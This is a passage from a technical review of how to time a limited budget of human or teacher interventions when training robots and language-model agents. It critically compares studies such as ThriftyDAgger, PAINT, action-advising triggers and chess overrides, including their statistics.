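| Never | 0 | 30.0% |
| At every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |
| When the trained helper asked (middle price) | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| At random steps | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| Where success looked unlikely | 1.0 | 42.5% |

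These percentages come from only 40 test tasks, so 62.5% means 25 successes and 47.5% means 19. A 95% confidence interval for the helper's success rate runs from about 47% to 76%. The helper's advantage over random placement is 15 percentage points, with an interval from about −7 to 37 if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so the experiment doesn't establish that the helper chose better moments than chance. Comparing the methods task by task might narrow the interval, but the paper gives only totals. The advantage over no help is clearer, at 32.5 points with an interval from 12 to 53. It is also uncertain whether one intervention nearly matches constant help, because the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 26 points in favour of constant help to 16 points against it.

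Other results in the paper point in the same direction but are mixed. On the easier task, the helper succeeded 60.0% of the time with 1.6 interventions, compared with 50% for random placement with 1.5. On the harder task, Min and colleagues also tried a different kind of help, a short search that uses a learned score to choose among up to five actions proposed by the agent. With this help, the helper reached 45% and random placement 43%, both with 1.4 interventions, a difference of one task.

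The helper also used more interventions than predicted. At the lowest penalty per intervention on the harder task, dynamic programming predicted 1.1 interventions per task and the helper used 2.2. This is separate from the variation between episodes, because here even the average was wrong. One likely cause is that the helper must make decisions in states the table never contained. When Min and colleagues trained it only on states that the computed schedule would visit, it used about five or six interventions at the lowest penalty, compared with a predicted 0.76. The prediction also discounts later interventions, counting each as less than one, which pushes it below the true number.

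### Why low chances of success were a poor guide

A more obvious method is to intervene wherever the success model predicts failure. Min and colleagues tested this by intervening when the predicted chance of success fell below a threshold. The predictions worked well for picking out whole tasks that the agent would fail, but poorly for picking out single steps. On the harder task, this method did slightly worse than placing about the same number of interventions at random.

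They attribute this to control passing back and forth between the models. The stronger model takes one action, the predicted chance of success rises above the threshold, and the weaker model takes over again. The weaker model soon gets into the same kind of trouble, the prediction falls, and the stronger model takes another single action. In an example the paper plots, this repeats until the agent is stuck in states with low chances of success, while a run with random interventions finishes the task at step 10.

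The threshold is based on the chance of success, but the dynamic program depends on how much help would raise that chance. When the chance is low, help may not raise it, because the task may be hopeless even with help. If help does raise it, the benefit may disappear once the weaker model is back in control. The transition table accounts for this because it records what the weaker model did after each intervention.

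The evidence that the threshold does worse than random placement is weak. On the harder task, the difference is 17 successes against 19. With GPT-4o mini as the agent and GPT-4o as the overseer, the difference is larger, 30% against 48%, but random placement also used slightly more interventions (1.2 against 0.9). The order reverses in one comparison, GPT-4o mini with the search method, where the threshold reached 50% with 2.5 interventions and random placement reached 32.5% with 3.9. The explanation is plausible, but the results don't show that random placement is better in general.

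### Budgets for machines that correct people

Two further studies reverse the roles, so that a machine corrects a person. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2022), a pilot flies a simulated lunar lander and a program, the copilot, can replace the pilot's action. The pilots are also programs, built to imitate human weaknesses. For example, one repeats its previous action 80% of the time, and another acts at random 25% of the time.

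Their hard budget works like the dynamic program above, except that the copilot learns the values by trial and error. Its inputs are the state of the lander, the action the pilot is about to take and the number of interventions left. When none are left, the pilot's action always goes through, and the copilot loses some reward if it tries to intervene. Tan and colleagues compare this with a fixed penalty per intervention and with a penalty that rises when the copilot intervenes more often than a target rate and falls when it intervenes less. Unlike Min and colleagues, they don't discount later interventions, because that would make the penalty for help smaller as an episode goes on.

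The hard budget did about as well as an earlier method for three of the four pilots and worse than either kind of penalty. Some of this gap is expected, because comparing methods at the same average intervention rate favors a soft budget. But the hard budget did extremely poorly with the pilot that repeats its actions. Tan and colleagues explain that this pilot takes far more steps to land, so it needs a larger budget. A cap that suits a short episode can be much too small for a long one, which is a reason to consider the length of the task when setting it.

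The self-adjusting penalty has the opposite weakness of intervening too often when the target is low. Even with a target of zero, it intervened enough to raise the pilots' scores well above their solo scores. Tan and colleagues note that the copilot still intervenes whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty, whatever the target, and that the method is unsuitable for a user who wants very few interventions. This undercuts their suggestion that a user can set the target to 10% and expect to lose control no more often than that.

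The chess study, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, limits the average share of moves that the machine may override. Its main contribution is about how to value a correction. A chess engine recommends the move that is best if both sides play perfectly afterwards. A weaker player may not be able to follow it up, and may do better with a simpler move. Narayanan and colleagues therefore trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given strength move and how their games end. The gain from an override is then

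$$Q^{H}(s,a) - V^{H}(s),$$

the expected result if the machine plays move $a$ and the human plays the rest of the game, minus the expected result if the human plays this move too.

If the machine may intervene only once in a game, the move with the highest $Q^H$ is optimal, and choosing when to intervene is a stopping problem like the four-step one. With more interventions, the formula is an approximation because it leaves out any further help the human will get, using $V_{t+1}(s',0)$ as the value of the next state instead of the correct $V_{t+1}(s',b-1)$. The machine overrides the human whenever the estimated gain exceeds a fixed threshold, which determines how often it intervenes on average.

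In simulated games, a single override chosen this way gave players rated 800 (weak amateurs) a win rate over 2 percentage points higher than the engine's move did. For players rated 2400, the difference was about 0.3 points. As the approximation would suggest, the advantage disappeared when overrides became frequent. This happened when the machine was choosing about half the moves for players rated 800, and about one move in twenty for players rated 2400.

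Narayanan and colleagues then had 20 people play 600 games, each starting just after one of three moves: the human move, the engine's move or the move chosen with the human model. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the move chosen with the human model. For the strongest players, that move did no better than the engine's. The researchers used only positions where the model predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points, so the results don't show how much the method would help in ordinary games. They also chose when to intervene, so the experiment tested only which move to play.

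The same mathematics applies to a person who corrects a robot, because it requires only a default policy, a way to override it and a limit on overrides. As in chess, the correction should suit whoever continues from it, so a person who takes hold of the gripper should put the gear where the robot is most likely to succeed afterwards, rather than where a human hand could finish the job most easily. Min and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when frequent interventions led their weaker model into unfamiliar states, where it chose commands that didn't exist. Predicting what happens after a correction should be easier with a robot than with a chess player, since the robot's policy is a program that one can run in simulation.

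Other parts carry over less well. Tan's copilot sees each action before it takes effect and can freely evaluate every step. A person usually sees the robot's action only as it happens, and can't compare its gain with a threshold of 0.695 in a fraction of a second. The pilots and the chess model also had fixed policies, whereas a robot's policy changes during training, so a table of values computed at the start may be wrong a hundred episodes later.

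## Is it better to intervene early or late?

"Early" can mean near the start of an episode or near the start of training, and the answers can differ. For example, a person might do best to correct the final step of each episode during the first week of training and then stop.

### Ten steps and one correction

Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one the agent has a 10% chance of making an error that ends the episode. The overseer gets no warning of these errors. Before the episode starts, they pick one step where they will choose the action themselves, which makes that step safe.

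Without help, the agent finishes with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 34.9%. Help at any one step leaves nine risky steps and raises the probability to $0.9^9$, or 38.7%. If only finishing counts, all ten steps are equally good places to intervene.

This changes if the agent earns a point for each completed step. Without help, it completes $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{10} = 5.86$ steps on average. If the overseer makes step $j$ safe, the probability of completing step $k$ rises from $0.9^k$ to $0.9^{k-1}$ for step $j$ and every later step. Adding up these increases gives a gain of

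$$0.9^{\,j-1} - 0.9^{10},$$

which is largest at the first step.

| Step made safe | Chance of finishing | Expected completed steps | Average interventions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 5.86 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 6.51 | 1 |
| 5 | 38.7% | 6.17 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 38.7% | 5.90 | 0.39 |

The last column matters under a soft budget, which limits the average number of interventions per episode. An overseer who waits for step 10 never intervenes in 61% of episodes, because the agent fails first. They could correct both of the last two steps and still average only 0.86 interventions per episode, fewer than an overseer who always corrects step 1, and the chance of finishing would be 43.0%. So if only finishing counts, late corrections are the better use of a soft budget. Under a hard cap of one intervention per episode, unused interventions can't be carried over to other episodes.

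### Risks, warnings and repairs

The ten steps above are equally dangerous, which is rare in practice. Suppose the risk at step 10 is 30% and the other risks stay at 10%. Correcting step 10 then gives a 38.7% chance of finishing, against 30.1% for correcting step 1. But correcting step 1 still gives a higher expected number of completed steps, 6.43 against 5.90. The better step to correct therefore depends on whether the task rewards finishing or each completed step, and the overseer has to know which.

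Some corrections have longer-lasting effects than others, and these are worth more if they come early enough for the effects to accumulate. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a program that controls insulin doses with a limited number of interventions. The program used about 41% of its interventions on a kind whose effect outlasts the decision when it had 50 or 100 available, and about 20% when it had 200. This result concerns the choice between kinds of intervention, so it supports intervening early only where an early correction has the longer effect.

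The strongest reason to wait is that the overseer may learn something. Suppose they can see each error coming, just in time to prevent it. They then keep their one intervention until the first warning, and the episode fails only if the agent is about to make a second error. The chance of finishing rises to

$$0.9^{10} + 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 = 73.6\%.$$

Even if they recognise only half of the errors in time, and intervene only when they see one coming, the chance is 54.2%. Both figures are far above the 38.7% from intervening at a step chosen in advance. As in the four-step problem, they should become less selective as the end approaches.

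Waiting works equally well if the overseer can't foresee errors but can repair them. The overseer lets the agent make its first error and then undoes it, which again gives 73.6%. If errors are permanent and come without warning, waiting has no benefit. Robots make both repairable and permanent errors. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of self-improving robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, that restoring earlier software does not repair a damaged object. A person can let the gearbox robot miss the gear and try again, but they should stop it before it forces the shaft and cracks the housing.

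It can also be hard to tell when an error began. A gripper may approach at a bad angle several steps before anything looks wrong. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands with human help, therefore penalises the robot's last few steps before a takeover. The penalty is largest for the final step and smaller for earlier ones, whose contribution is less certain. After a set number of takeovers in an episode, further ones bring no penalty, so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward. If the person could recognise the bad approach, they might correct it with one small movement instead of rescuing the grasp later.

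### What the agent gets to practise

Early help also gives the agent more practice at later steps. In the ten-step task, an agent with no help reaches step 10 in 39% of episodes. If the overseer always makes step 1 safe, the agent reaches step 10 in 43%. The difference is much larger when the first step is hard. If the agent failed the first step 90% of the time, making that step safe would give it ten times as much practice at every later step.

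However, spending the budget early leaves no corrections for later steps. Over 100 episodes, an overseer who always corrects step 1 supplies 100 examples of what to do there and none for steps 2 to 10, which the agent must learn from rewards alone. An overseer who waits for step 10 supplies about 39 examples of that step, and the agent gets no help in reaching it. As a compromise, the overseer could correct the first step until the agent can manage it, then move on to the next step that stops it.

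Helping an agent past a difficult step does not necessarily teach it to take that step itself. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PIVOT* with language models that solve logic puzzles. They tried an existing method, POPE, in which a stronger model writes the opening of a solution and the student model continues from there. On Survo, a number puzzle, the student made little progress even when the openings came from correct solutions. Its training rewards improved once the researchers also trained it to reproduce the openings.

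The same paper contains a direct test of early against later help at a fixed budget. For each puzzle, the student makes eight attempts during training, six alone and two with help. In each attempt with help, the stronger model takes over once, for at most 4,096 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), and the student then finishes. Yang and colleagues varied only how much the student wrote before the takeover. The table gives the average percentage of correct solutions after training:

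| Tokens the student wrote before the takeover | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 14.8 | 0.6 |
| 512 | 50.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,024 | 49.9 | 17.9 | 3.8 |
| 2,048 | 51.6 | 12.5 | 3.3 |

On all three puzzles, letting the student make a short attempt before the stronger model took over worked better than having the stronger model help from the start. One possible reason is that openings mostly restate the problem, so a later takeover puts the teaching where the reasoning happens. To check this, the researchers had the stronger model write the opening as well. If only position mattered, this should have worked at least as well, but on Minesweeper it worked much worse. They conclude that the student learns more from help that builds on its own partial solution, including its mistakes.

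On Minesweeper, however, the latest takeover did worse than help from the start. Each attempt is limited to 8,192 tokens. After a full-length takeover at token 2,048, the student has only 2,048 tokens left to revise its reasoning and answer, half as many as after a takeover at the start. Yang and colleagues saw more attempts run out of tokens when help came later. A robot with a 30-step limit could have the same problem, since a correction at step 28 leaves little time to use it.

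The table has one number per position and no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. The takeovers also last for up to half of the attempt, whereas a person correcting a robot may supply a single movement. But the experiment holds the amount of help fixed and varies its timing, which most studies of human correction do not do.

### Saving checks for later in the week

The choice between intervening early and late matters only if the budget is too small for every useful intervention. The clearest measurements of this trade-off come from a problem with a budget of checks instead of corrections. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues study an agent that must remember to act when an outside condition changes, for example to release an order once a supplier's website shows that an inspection has passed. The agent can detect the change only by checking,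 and it has a fixed number of checks for a simulated week.

The BudgetPM method has one version that looks only at the present and another that plans ahead. To isolate the value of planning, the researchers trained two programs of the same form on the same information. One imitated a rule that picks the most useful checks at the present step, and the other imitated schedules computed in hindsight for the whole week. They scored the agent from 0 to 100, deducting points when it missed an action that was due or took one that was not. Making every relevant check would take about 209 checks a week.

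| Checks allowed per week | Gain from planning, first 30 test weeks | Gain from planning, another 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83 | 1.37 |
| 21 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 31 | not tested | 0 |
| 42 | not tested | 0 |

With 31 or more checks, both kinds of example led to the same program, so choosing by present value was enough. The paper's headline gain of 1.92 to 2.58 points, at 10 and 21 checks, is over a different baseline, the best of three hand-designed timetables. That timetable scheduled extra checks when a deadline was near and needed 20–50% more checks to match the planner.

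With ten checks, the planner spent its budget later than a simpler program did, but still used most of it in the first half of the week. The simpler program, which checked whenever the present value looked high enough, used 7.5 checks in the first quarter and had none left for the second half. The planner used 3.7 in the first quarter, 5.3 in the second, 1.0 in the third and none in the last. Useful opportunities were spread almost evenly over the week, so the planner also missed many late ones. This matters little if those opportunities are worth no more than the ones it used.

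Some of the planner's advantage probably doesn't come from timing. On the second set of test weeks, Di and colleagues compared the best schedule in hindsight with a rule that used the exact gain from each check at the present step but did not account for later steps. With equal numbers of checks, the hindsight schedule's advantage was only 0.74 points at a budget of ten and 0.37 at 21. The trained planner's gains were larger, at 1.37 and 1.05 points. The two comparisons use different runs, so their results can't be subtracted directly, but better scheduling alone should have produced smaller gains. Perhaps the planned schedules were also easier to imitate.

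Another experiment kept the budget at 21 and added 21 opportunities to the week. The advantage of perfect hindsight rose from zero to 0.65 points, which is good evidence that competition for checks makes planning useful. The trained planner's advantage rose from 0.41 to 0.84, but the confidence interval for that increase includes zero.

The person correcting the gearbox robot needs to plan only if the budget is smaller than the number of critical steps. With a third intervention, they could correct every critical step as it comes.

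The analogy is imperfect because events in the simulated week happen at fixed times whatever the agent checks, whereas a correction changes what happens next. Saving an episode at step 4 creates a need for help at step 17 that would not have existed if the episode had ended. The need for corrections therefore depends partly on how the person spends the budget. The agent also doesn't learn from its checks, so these results apply only to assisted performance, not to training an agent that will work alone.

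### Early and late in training

The simplest argument for correcting a robot early in training is that it benefits from the lesson in every later episode. Suppose one correction permanently raises its success rate by 10 percentage points. In a training run of 100 episodes, learning the lesson in episode 5 adds an average of 9.5 successes, compared with 0.5 in episode 95. But the finished robot is equally good either way. Early help leads to better autonomous performance after training only if it makes further learning possible, or if a late lesson would leave too little time to practise.

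Early intervention often makes further learning possible. When every attempt fails and earns the same reward, the agent can't tell which of its actions were better. A few early successes can give it a basis for comparison. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to guide a robot until it starts to learn from rewards. The guidance becomes sparser as the reward improves and stops permanently when the average reward passes 3. Robots that were still stuck tended to stay around 2.

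Early guidance can make learning much faster. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), an agent with early guidance matched its teacher by about episode 20, while an agent with none took until about episode 110. The result was similar whether the guidance faded gradually or stopped after three training intervals. This is evidence that early help is better than none, but there was no comparison with the same amount of help given later. The teacher also influenced the training updates directly instead of making a limited number of corrections.

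Helping an agent for too long can harm its learning. A flawed teacher will eventually hold back a student that could surpass it. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that excessive guidance kept a language model from developing robust reasoning of its own. These are reasons to stop intervening once the agent no longer needs help, even if some of the budget remains.

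In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find that point. They train language models on open-ended tasks such as writing and medical questions, and early in training they add hints about criteria that the model often misses. They compare the average reward with and without hints, and remove the hints when the gap stops shrinking. In tests without hints, models trained this way scored higher on average than models trained without hints, by 1.3 points at the smaller of two model sizes and 3.3 points at the larger. For a robot, the equivalent would be the gap between assisted and autonomous performance. But measuring that gap takes extra episodes, and Hou and colleagues chose their stopping point from a preliminary run, which may be impractical for a robot laboratory.

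There is also a good argument for saving some corrections for later. Early in training, an agent makes many errors that disappear with practice, so correcting them helps little. The errors that remain after a hundred episodes are more likely to be ones the agent can't fix alone. In a long task, the agent may not reach the difficult final steps until late in training. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, no single schedule suited every student agent.

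### Two schedules used on real robots

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, wrote down a timing protocol for people who train robot arms. Their eight tasks include closing a bin, inserting a USB plug and hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The robot starts with 20 human demonstrations of the task, and the operator then follows four rules:

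1. For the first three to five episodes, take over completely and finish the task.
2. After that, when the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the episode times out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice at the same place, intervene in the next episode at the earliest point where the deviation begins.
4. If it fails five episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

Under this protocol, the operator gives most of the help early in training. Once they have identified a recurring error, they intervene earlier in the episode than they would if they waited for something to go wrong.

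The second rule gives up an episode that the operator could have saved. This lowers assisted performance, but it lets the robot experience the result of its action and lets the operator find out whether the error is a habit. An accident that happens in 5% of episodes will occur in both of two given episodes 0.25% of the time, while a habit that appears in 80% of episodes will do so 64% of the time. Waiting for a repeat therefore avoids using corrections on most accidents. Waiting is sensible only where a failed attempt does no lasting damage, and Zhao and colleagues restrict how far the arm can move.

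How well the protocol fits a budget depends on whether the budget is measured in takeovers or steps. The opening phase uses one takeover per episode, but its five complete demonstrations of closing the bin could use up to 450 steps, because an episode can last 90 steps. A small cap on corrected steps per episode would rule out this phase, though a cap across all of training might allow it.

Zhao and colleagues say that correcting every minor mistake made robots too reliant on help and slowed training. They base this on practice and report no comparison with another protocol. All the learning methods in their study used the same protocol, so it doesn't explain why their own method succeeded in all 15 test trials of hanging the knot while two other reinforcement learning methods never did. They also admit that operators can't follow the protocol's rules strictly.

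The second study, *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trained a two-armed wheeled robot to place bread on a plate, sweep up litter, and carry bread from one table to another. The robot began with a policy learned from demonstrations and practised each task for 25 to 40 minutes. One operator intervened when failure was imminent but still avoidable, rather than on a planned timetable. For instance, the operator stepped in when the gripper began to release the bread beside the plate.

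The operator controlled about 15–20% of steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. In a 300-step episode, that is a drop from about 45–60 steps to at most nine. Over the same period, success at placing bread rose from 50% to 95% and success at sweeping rose from 45% to 90%, each measured in 20 trials. The longer task improved less, from 22.5% to 40% on a score that gives half credit for picking up the bread.

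The share of interventions fell because, under the operator's rule, a robot that makes fewer dangerous errors triggers fewer rescues. The decline does not show that reducing help on a fixed timetable would work, or that giving more corrections early beats spreading the same number evenly. Gong and colleagues used one robot and did not repeat the training runs to measure chance variation. Their figures suggest a problem with using the same cap in every episode. A cap of 20 steps would have cut off more than half of the operator's help at the start of training, and most of the allowance would have gone unused by the end.

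## How can the moments worth correcting be recognised?

In both robot studies, a person watched the robot and decided when to intervene. A program can instead use a trigger, a rule or learned model that makes this decision at each step. An ideal trigger would compare the gain from a correction now with the value of saving it for later, as the dynamic program did. Those values are unknown while the agent is still learning, so practical triggers use quantities that are easier to measure. They differ mainly in what information they need.

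### Triggers for a teacher that has mastered the task

Torrey and Taylor compared four rules for when a teacher program that has already learned the task should advise a student. The simplest, early advising, needs no information about the state. The teacher advises the student at every step until the budget runs out.

Importance advising saves the budget for critical states. The teacher measures importance with its own Q-function:

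$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The teacher gives advice when the importance $I(s)$ is at least a threshold $t$. Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost to the left, and the teacher's values are 900 for going up, 880 for right and 500 for left. The importance is $900 - 500 = 400$, so a teacher with a threshold of 200 gives advice. In an empty corridor with values of 700 and 690, the importance is 10 and the teacher gives none. Clouse had used the same formula with the learner's own partly learned values to measure the learner's confidence.

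Advice at the junction is wasted if the student would have gone up anyway. In mistake correcting, the student therefore announces its action first, and the teacher advises only if the state is important and the teacher would have chosen a different action. In predictive advising, the student doesn't announce its action. Instead, after each episode, the teacher trains a classifier on the student's recent choices and uses it to predict the next ones.

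Even mistake correcting can waste advice on trivial mistakes. If the student at the junction announces that it will go right, correcting it gains only 20 points, but the trigger's formula gives the state a value of 400 because it uses the worst action instead of the student's.

The experiments used Pac-Man and a simpler task called Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses a point at every step. Over the whole of training, the teacher could give 100 pieces of advice in Mountain Car and 1,000 in Pac-Man. Some Pac-Man students perceived the game through 16 simple features and others through seven carefully designed ones, which allow much higher scores. Torrey and Taylor compared the areas under the students' learning curves, which are larger when students learn faster or score higher.

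Mistake correcting generally worked best in Pac-Man, followed by predictive advising, importance advising and early advising. For students with 16 features, even early advising helped a lot. For seven-feature students with a seven-feature teacher, every trigger except early advising was significantly better than no advice. When a 16-feature teacher advised a seven-feature student, only the two triggers that took account of the student's mistakes helped.

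Predictive advising depends on how accurately the teacher predicts the student's actions. In most Pac-Man pairings the teacher predicted 79–86% of them correctly, and predictive advising beat importance advising. In one pairing the accuracy was 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car the accuracy was only 44–59%, compared with 33% for random guessing, and predictive advising lost its advantage, while importance advising and mistake correcting remained slightly better than early advising.

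These comparisons favour the triggers with a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best, whereas early advising has nothing to tune. Someone training a single robot can't repeat the training ten times to find the right threshold.

While the student is learning, every trigger except early advising needs a teacher with reliable action values, and mistake correcting also needs a student that waits for a reply. All four stay within a hard budget over the whole of training. But the threshold doesn't change as the budget runs down, so the teacher may use its last piece of advice on a state that barely qualifies, just before a much more important one.

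### Uncertainty and novelty

If no such teacher is available to watch every step, the learner can decide when to ask, but it then has to rely on its own estimates. Two common signals are its uncertainty about the best action and the novelty of the current state.

Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) compared triggers of both kinds in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*. Their uncertainty trigger uses a neural network with adjustable random noise in its final layers. As the network learns, it relies less on the noisy parts in states it has trained on. The variance that the noise causes in the value of the agent's preferred action therefore measures its uncertainty.

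The novelty trigger uses two further networks, both with random initial weights. One never changes, and the other learns to reproduce its output on the states the agent has trained on. Their outputs still differ on unfamiliar states, so the squared difference between them measures novelty. The agent divides this squared difference by a threshold to get the probability of asking. With a threshold of 0.001, a squared difference of 0.0004 gives a 40% probability.

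Both signals fall with practice, even if the agent has practised the wrong thing. Suppose the gearbox robot has tried to thread the shaft at a slant 300 times and succeeded half the time. It has never tried a straight approach, which would succeed 90% of the time. Its estimate for the slanted approach is 50%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the state is familiar, so neither signal prompts a request for help even though the robot is using the worse approach.

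Ilhan and colleagues produced this failure in GridWorld, a small maze with pits. The agent has 50 steps to reach a goal, gets no reward anywhere else, and sometimes moves at random. The teacher is a program that follows the shortest path. When the teacher arrived a quarter of the way through training, agents with the uncertainty and novelty triggers had already settled on poor policies and failed to learn from its advice. This happened with budgets of both 5,000 and 50,000 pieces of advice, so a shortage of advice was not the cause.

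Advice novelty trains the second network only on states where the agent has received advice, so every state is still unfamiliar when a late teacher arrives, however much the agent has practised alone. Agents with this trigger learned from the late teacher at both budgets. However, they may also ask for advice in states they already handle well.

When the teacher was present from the start, the best trigger for advice depended on the budget. With 5,000 pieces of advice in GridWorld, every method worked reasonably well except asking at random, which was no better than no advice. Reaching the goal requires many correct moves in a row, and random asking keeps interrupting that sequence. With 50,000 pieces, early advising performed badly because the teacher controlled the entire first half of training, which left the agent little practice with its own policy.

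The researchers also tested five simplified Atari games, known as MinAtar, with 1.5 million training steps per game. A budget of 50,000 allowed advice on one step in thirty on average, comparable to one correction per attempt at the gearbox, and a budget of 250,000 allowed five times as much. The table gives the final scores, measured with no advice available, relative to early advising and averaged over the five games:

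| When the agent asked | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% |
| At random steps | +5.6% | +15.9% |
| When uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% |
| In novel states | +17.0% | +10.8% |
| Where advice was novel | +20.3% | +17.1% |

With the larger budget, random asking came close to the best trigger. One reason may be that Ilhan and colleagues tuned the other triggers for each game at the smaller budget. Another may be that random asking spaces out the advice, so the agent keeps practising its own policy. Measuring the area under the learning curve instead of the final score also changes the order. On this measure, the uncertainty trigger comes first with the larger budget, 40.1% above early advising, and advice novelty is 31.4% above early advising.

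The results behind the averages also differed widely between games. At the smaller budget, most of advice novelty's advantage came from Breakout, where it beat early advising by 62.5%. In the other four games, its average advantage was about 10%. In two of those, Freeway and Space Invaders, the choice of trigger made little difference to the final score.

At run time, these triggers need only the learner's own networks and a teacher who can answer. They stay within a hard budget over training by stopping when it is used up, but none adjusts to how much is left.

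### ThriftyDAgger: unfamiliar states and risky ones

A familiar state can still be difficult. By its fiftieth gearbox, the robot may have seen the shaft above the hole many times, but a small error still jams the shaft. ThriftyDAgger therefore calls the supervisor if either a novelty score or a risk score is too high.

To measure novelty, Hoque and colleagues train five copies of the robot's policy on different random samples of the person's recorded actions. In familiar states the copies propose similar actions. If they propose moving the gripper 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 centimetres, the variance is 0.004, whereas proposals of 1, −1, 0.5, 2 and −0.5 centimetres have a variance of 1.14. The novelty score is this variance, averaged over the components of the action, such as movement in each direction.

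The risk score is

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_G(s,a),$$

where $Q_G$ estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action $a$ and continues alone, with later success counting slightly less. A separate network learns this from recorded attempts. Its estimates are reliable only near the states in those recordings, so in an unfamiliar state the novelty score triggers a call whatever the risk score is.

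Choosing two thresholds by hand would be awkward, so the user gives a target rate of calls, $\alpha$. The program sets each threshold so that a fraction $\alpha$ of all the states the robot has visited under its own control score above it. With a target of 1% and 5,000 recorded states, 50 states have a novelty score above its threshold, and 50 have a risk score above its own. If these are different states, the robot would call in 100 of them, or 2%. This helps explain why the ring-threading experiment went so far over its target. Giving each score half the target would correct for this, but the actual call rate could still miss the target, since new states can differ from the recorded ones.

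The person keeps control until the robot would act much like them and its risk score falls below the median for past states. This condition is stricter than the one for calling the person, so the robot doesn't hand control back and forth at the border between safe and risky states.

On the ring-threading task, ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded without human help in 73 of 100 trials, while robots trained using only one of the scores each succeeded in 49. A robot trained with a person who watched constantly and decided when to take over succeeded in 57. Hoque and colleagues conclude that their trigger finds moments as informative as those chosen by an expert. But ThriftyDAgger obtained about 4,150 human actions during training, while the person who chose the timing supplied about 1,700, and the extra examples could explain the better result. The single-score versions also received fewer human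 actions than the full method, so that comparison has the same weakness.

A second simulated task, stacking one block on another, gives less support to the claim about timing. ThriftyDAgger again obtained more human actions, about 4,200 against 2,900, but its robot succeeded without help in 52 of 100 trials, compared with 56 when the person chose the timing. Combining the novelty and risk scores seemed to help, since novelty alone led to 31 successes and risk alone to 8.

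In the physical task, a surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided by camera images. After training, it succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 when the person chose when to intervene. This difference is too small to show which method is better. A robot that learned only from the initial demonstrations never succeeded.

The study with ten participants offers better evidence that timing matters. ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger called for help about equally often, an average of 8 and 10 times per session, but the three robots completed 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger. The robots also completed 5.1 tasks when participants watched all three and chose the moments themselves, even though the participants had no card game to play. Watching three robots at once was difficult, so this result is weak evidence of how well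 a person can judge a single robot.

ThriftyDAgger needs demonstrations, a way to recognise success and a supervisor who can take over when called. It can still call the supervisor at the wrong time, because its risk score, like the predicted-failure threshold in the household tasks, does not measure how much the supervisor's help would improve the robot's chances.

### Detecting states the robot cannot leave

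If a gear rolls off the table and the robot can't reach it, further practice is useless until someone puts it back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method for detecting such irreversible states, from which an agent can't get back to where it started. PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether a state is reversible. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks a person to reset the task, whereas in the methods above the overseer supplies an action.

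The classifier has to learn from examples that a person has labelled. Xie and colleagues noticed that once a run enters an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible too, so the person only has to find the first irreversible state instead of checking every step.

A person can use binary search to find where a run stops being reversible. In a run of 1,000 steps, they first look at step 500. If that state is still reversible, they look at step 750 next, and if not, step 250. Each answer halves the stretch that could contain the change, so labelling a whole run of $T$ steps takes about $\log_2 T$ answers, or about ten for 1,000 steps. The person gives these answers during the reset, so labelling doesn't require a separate visit.

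Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks. In a maze with inescapable trenches, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels, while earlier safety methods needed one for each of 200,000 steps. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg and can drop it off the table, PAINT needed about 2,080 labels and 124 resets, or roughly one reset per 25,000 steps.

PAINT also teaches the agent to avoid irreversible states. It treats entering one as if the agent would receive a reward slightly below the minimum at every later step. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the extra penalty is 0.1, and each later reward counts 99% as much as the one before, an action that leads to an irreversible state has the value

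$$\frac{0 - 0.1}{1 - 0.99} = -10.$$

The agent can always do better by avoiding the state. In the peg task and a task of moving a mug around a table, it needed fewer resets as training went on.

At run time the classifier needs only the current state. There is no hard budget, because the agent requests help whenever the classifier's estimate is low enough. A cap could be added, but an agent that got stuck after its last reset would waste the rest of the run.

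PAINT can fail to ask for help if irreversible states first appear late in training, because the classifier may have learned to treat everything as reversible. The agent may then stay stuck for a long time. The labelling also depends on accurate answers, since a mistake at the first midpoint would mislabel a large part of the run. Even when PAINT works, the trigger responds after the gear has fallen, so it can limit wasted practice but can't save the current attempt as a well-timed correction could.

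### Learning when to advise

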